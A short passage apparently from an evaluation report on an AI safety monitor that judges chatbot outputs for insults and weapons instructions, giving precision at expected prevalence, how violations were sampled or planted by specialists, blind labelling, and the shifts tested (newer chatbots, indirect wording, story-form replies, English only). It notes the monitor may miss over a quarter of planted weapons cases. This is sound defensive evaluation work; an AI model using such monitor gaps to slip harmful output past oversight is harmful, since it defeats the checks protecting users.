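| Precision at the expected prevalence | For insults, with 20 false alarms in 10,000 safe outputs: 32% if one output in 1,000 is an insult, 12% if three in 10,000 are |
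| How the team found the violations | Insults: weighted sample of live traffic, including unflagged outputs. Weapons instructions: planted by specialists, because the team found none in traffic |
| Who labelled them | Insults: three trained reviewers. Weapons instructions: two chemists. None of them saw the judge's verdicts |
| Which shifts the team tested | Two newer chatbots, indirect wording and replies written as stories. No languages other than English |

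This report shows that the monitor is reasonably good at finding insults, provided someone has time to dismiss two false alarms for every insult it catches. It might miss more than a quarter of even the planted cases that the specialists thought of for weapons instructions, so the developer would need another safeguard there.
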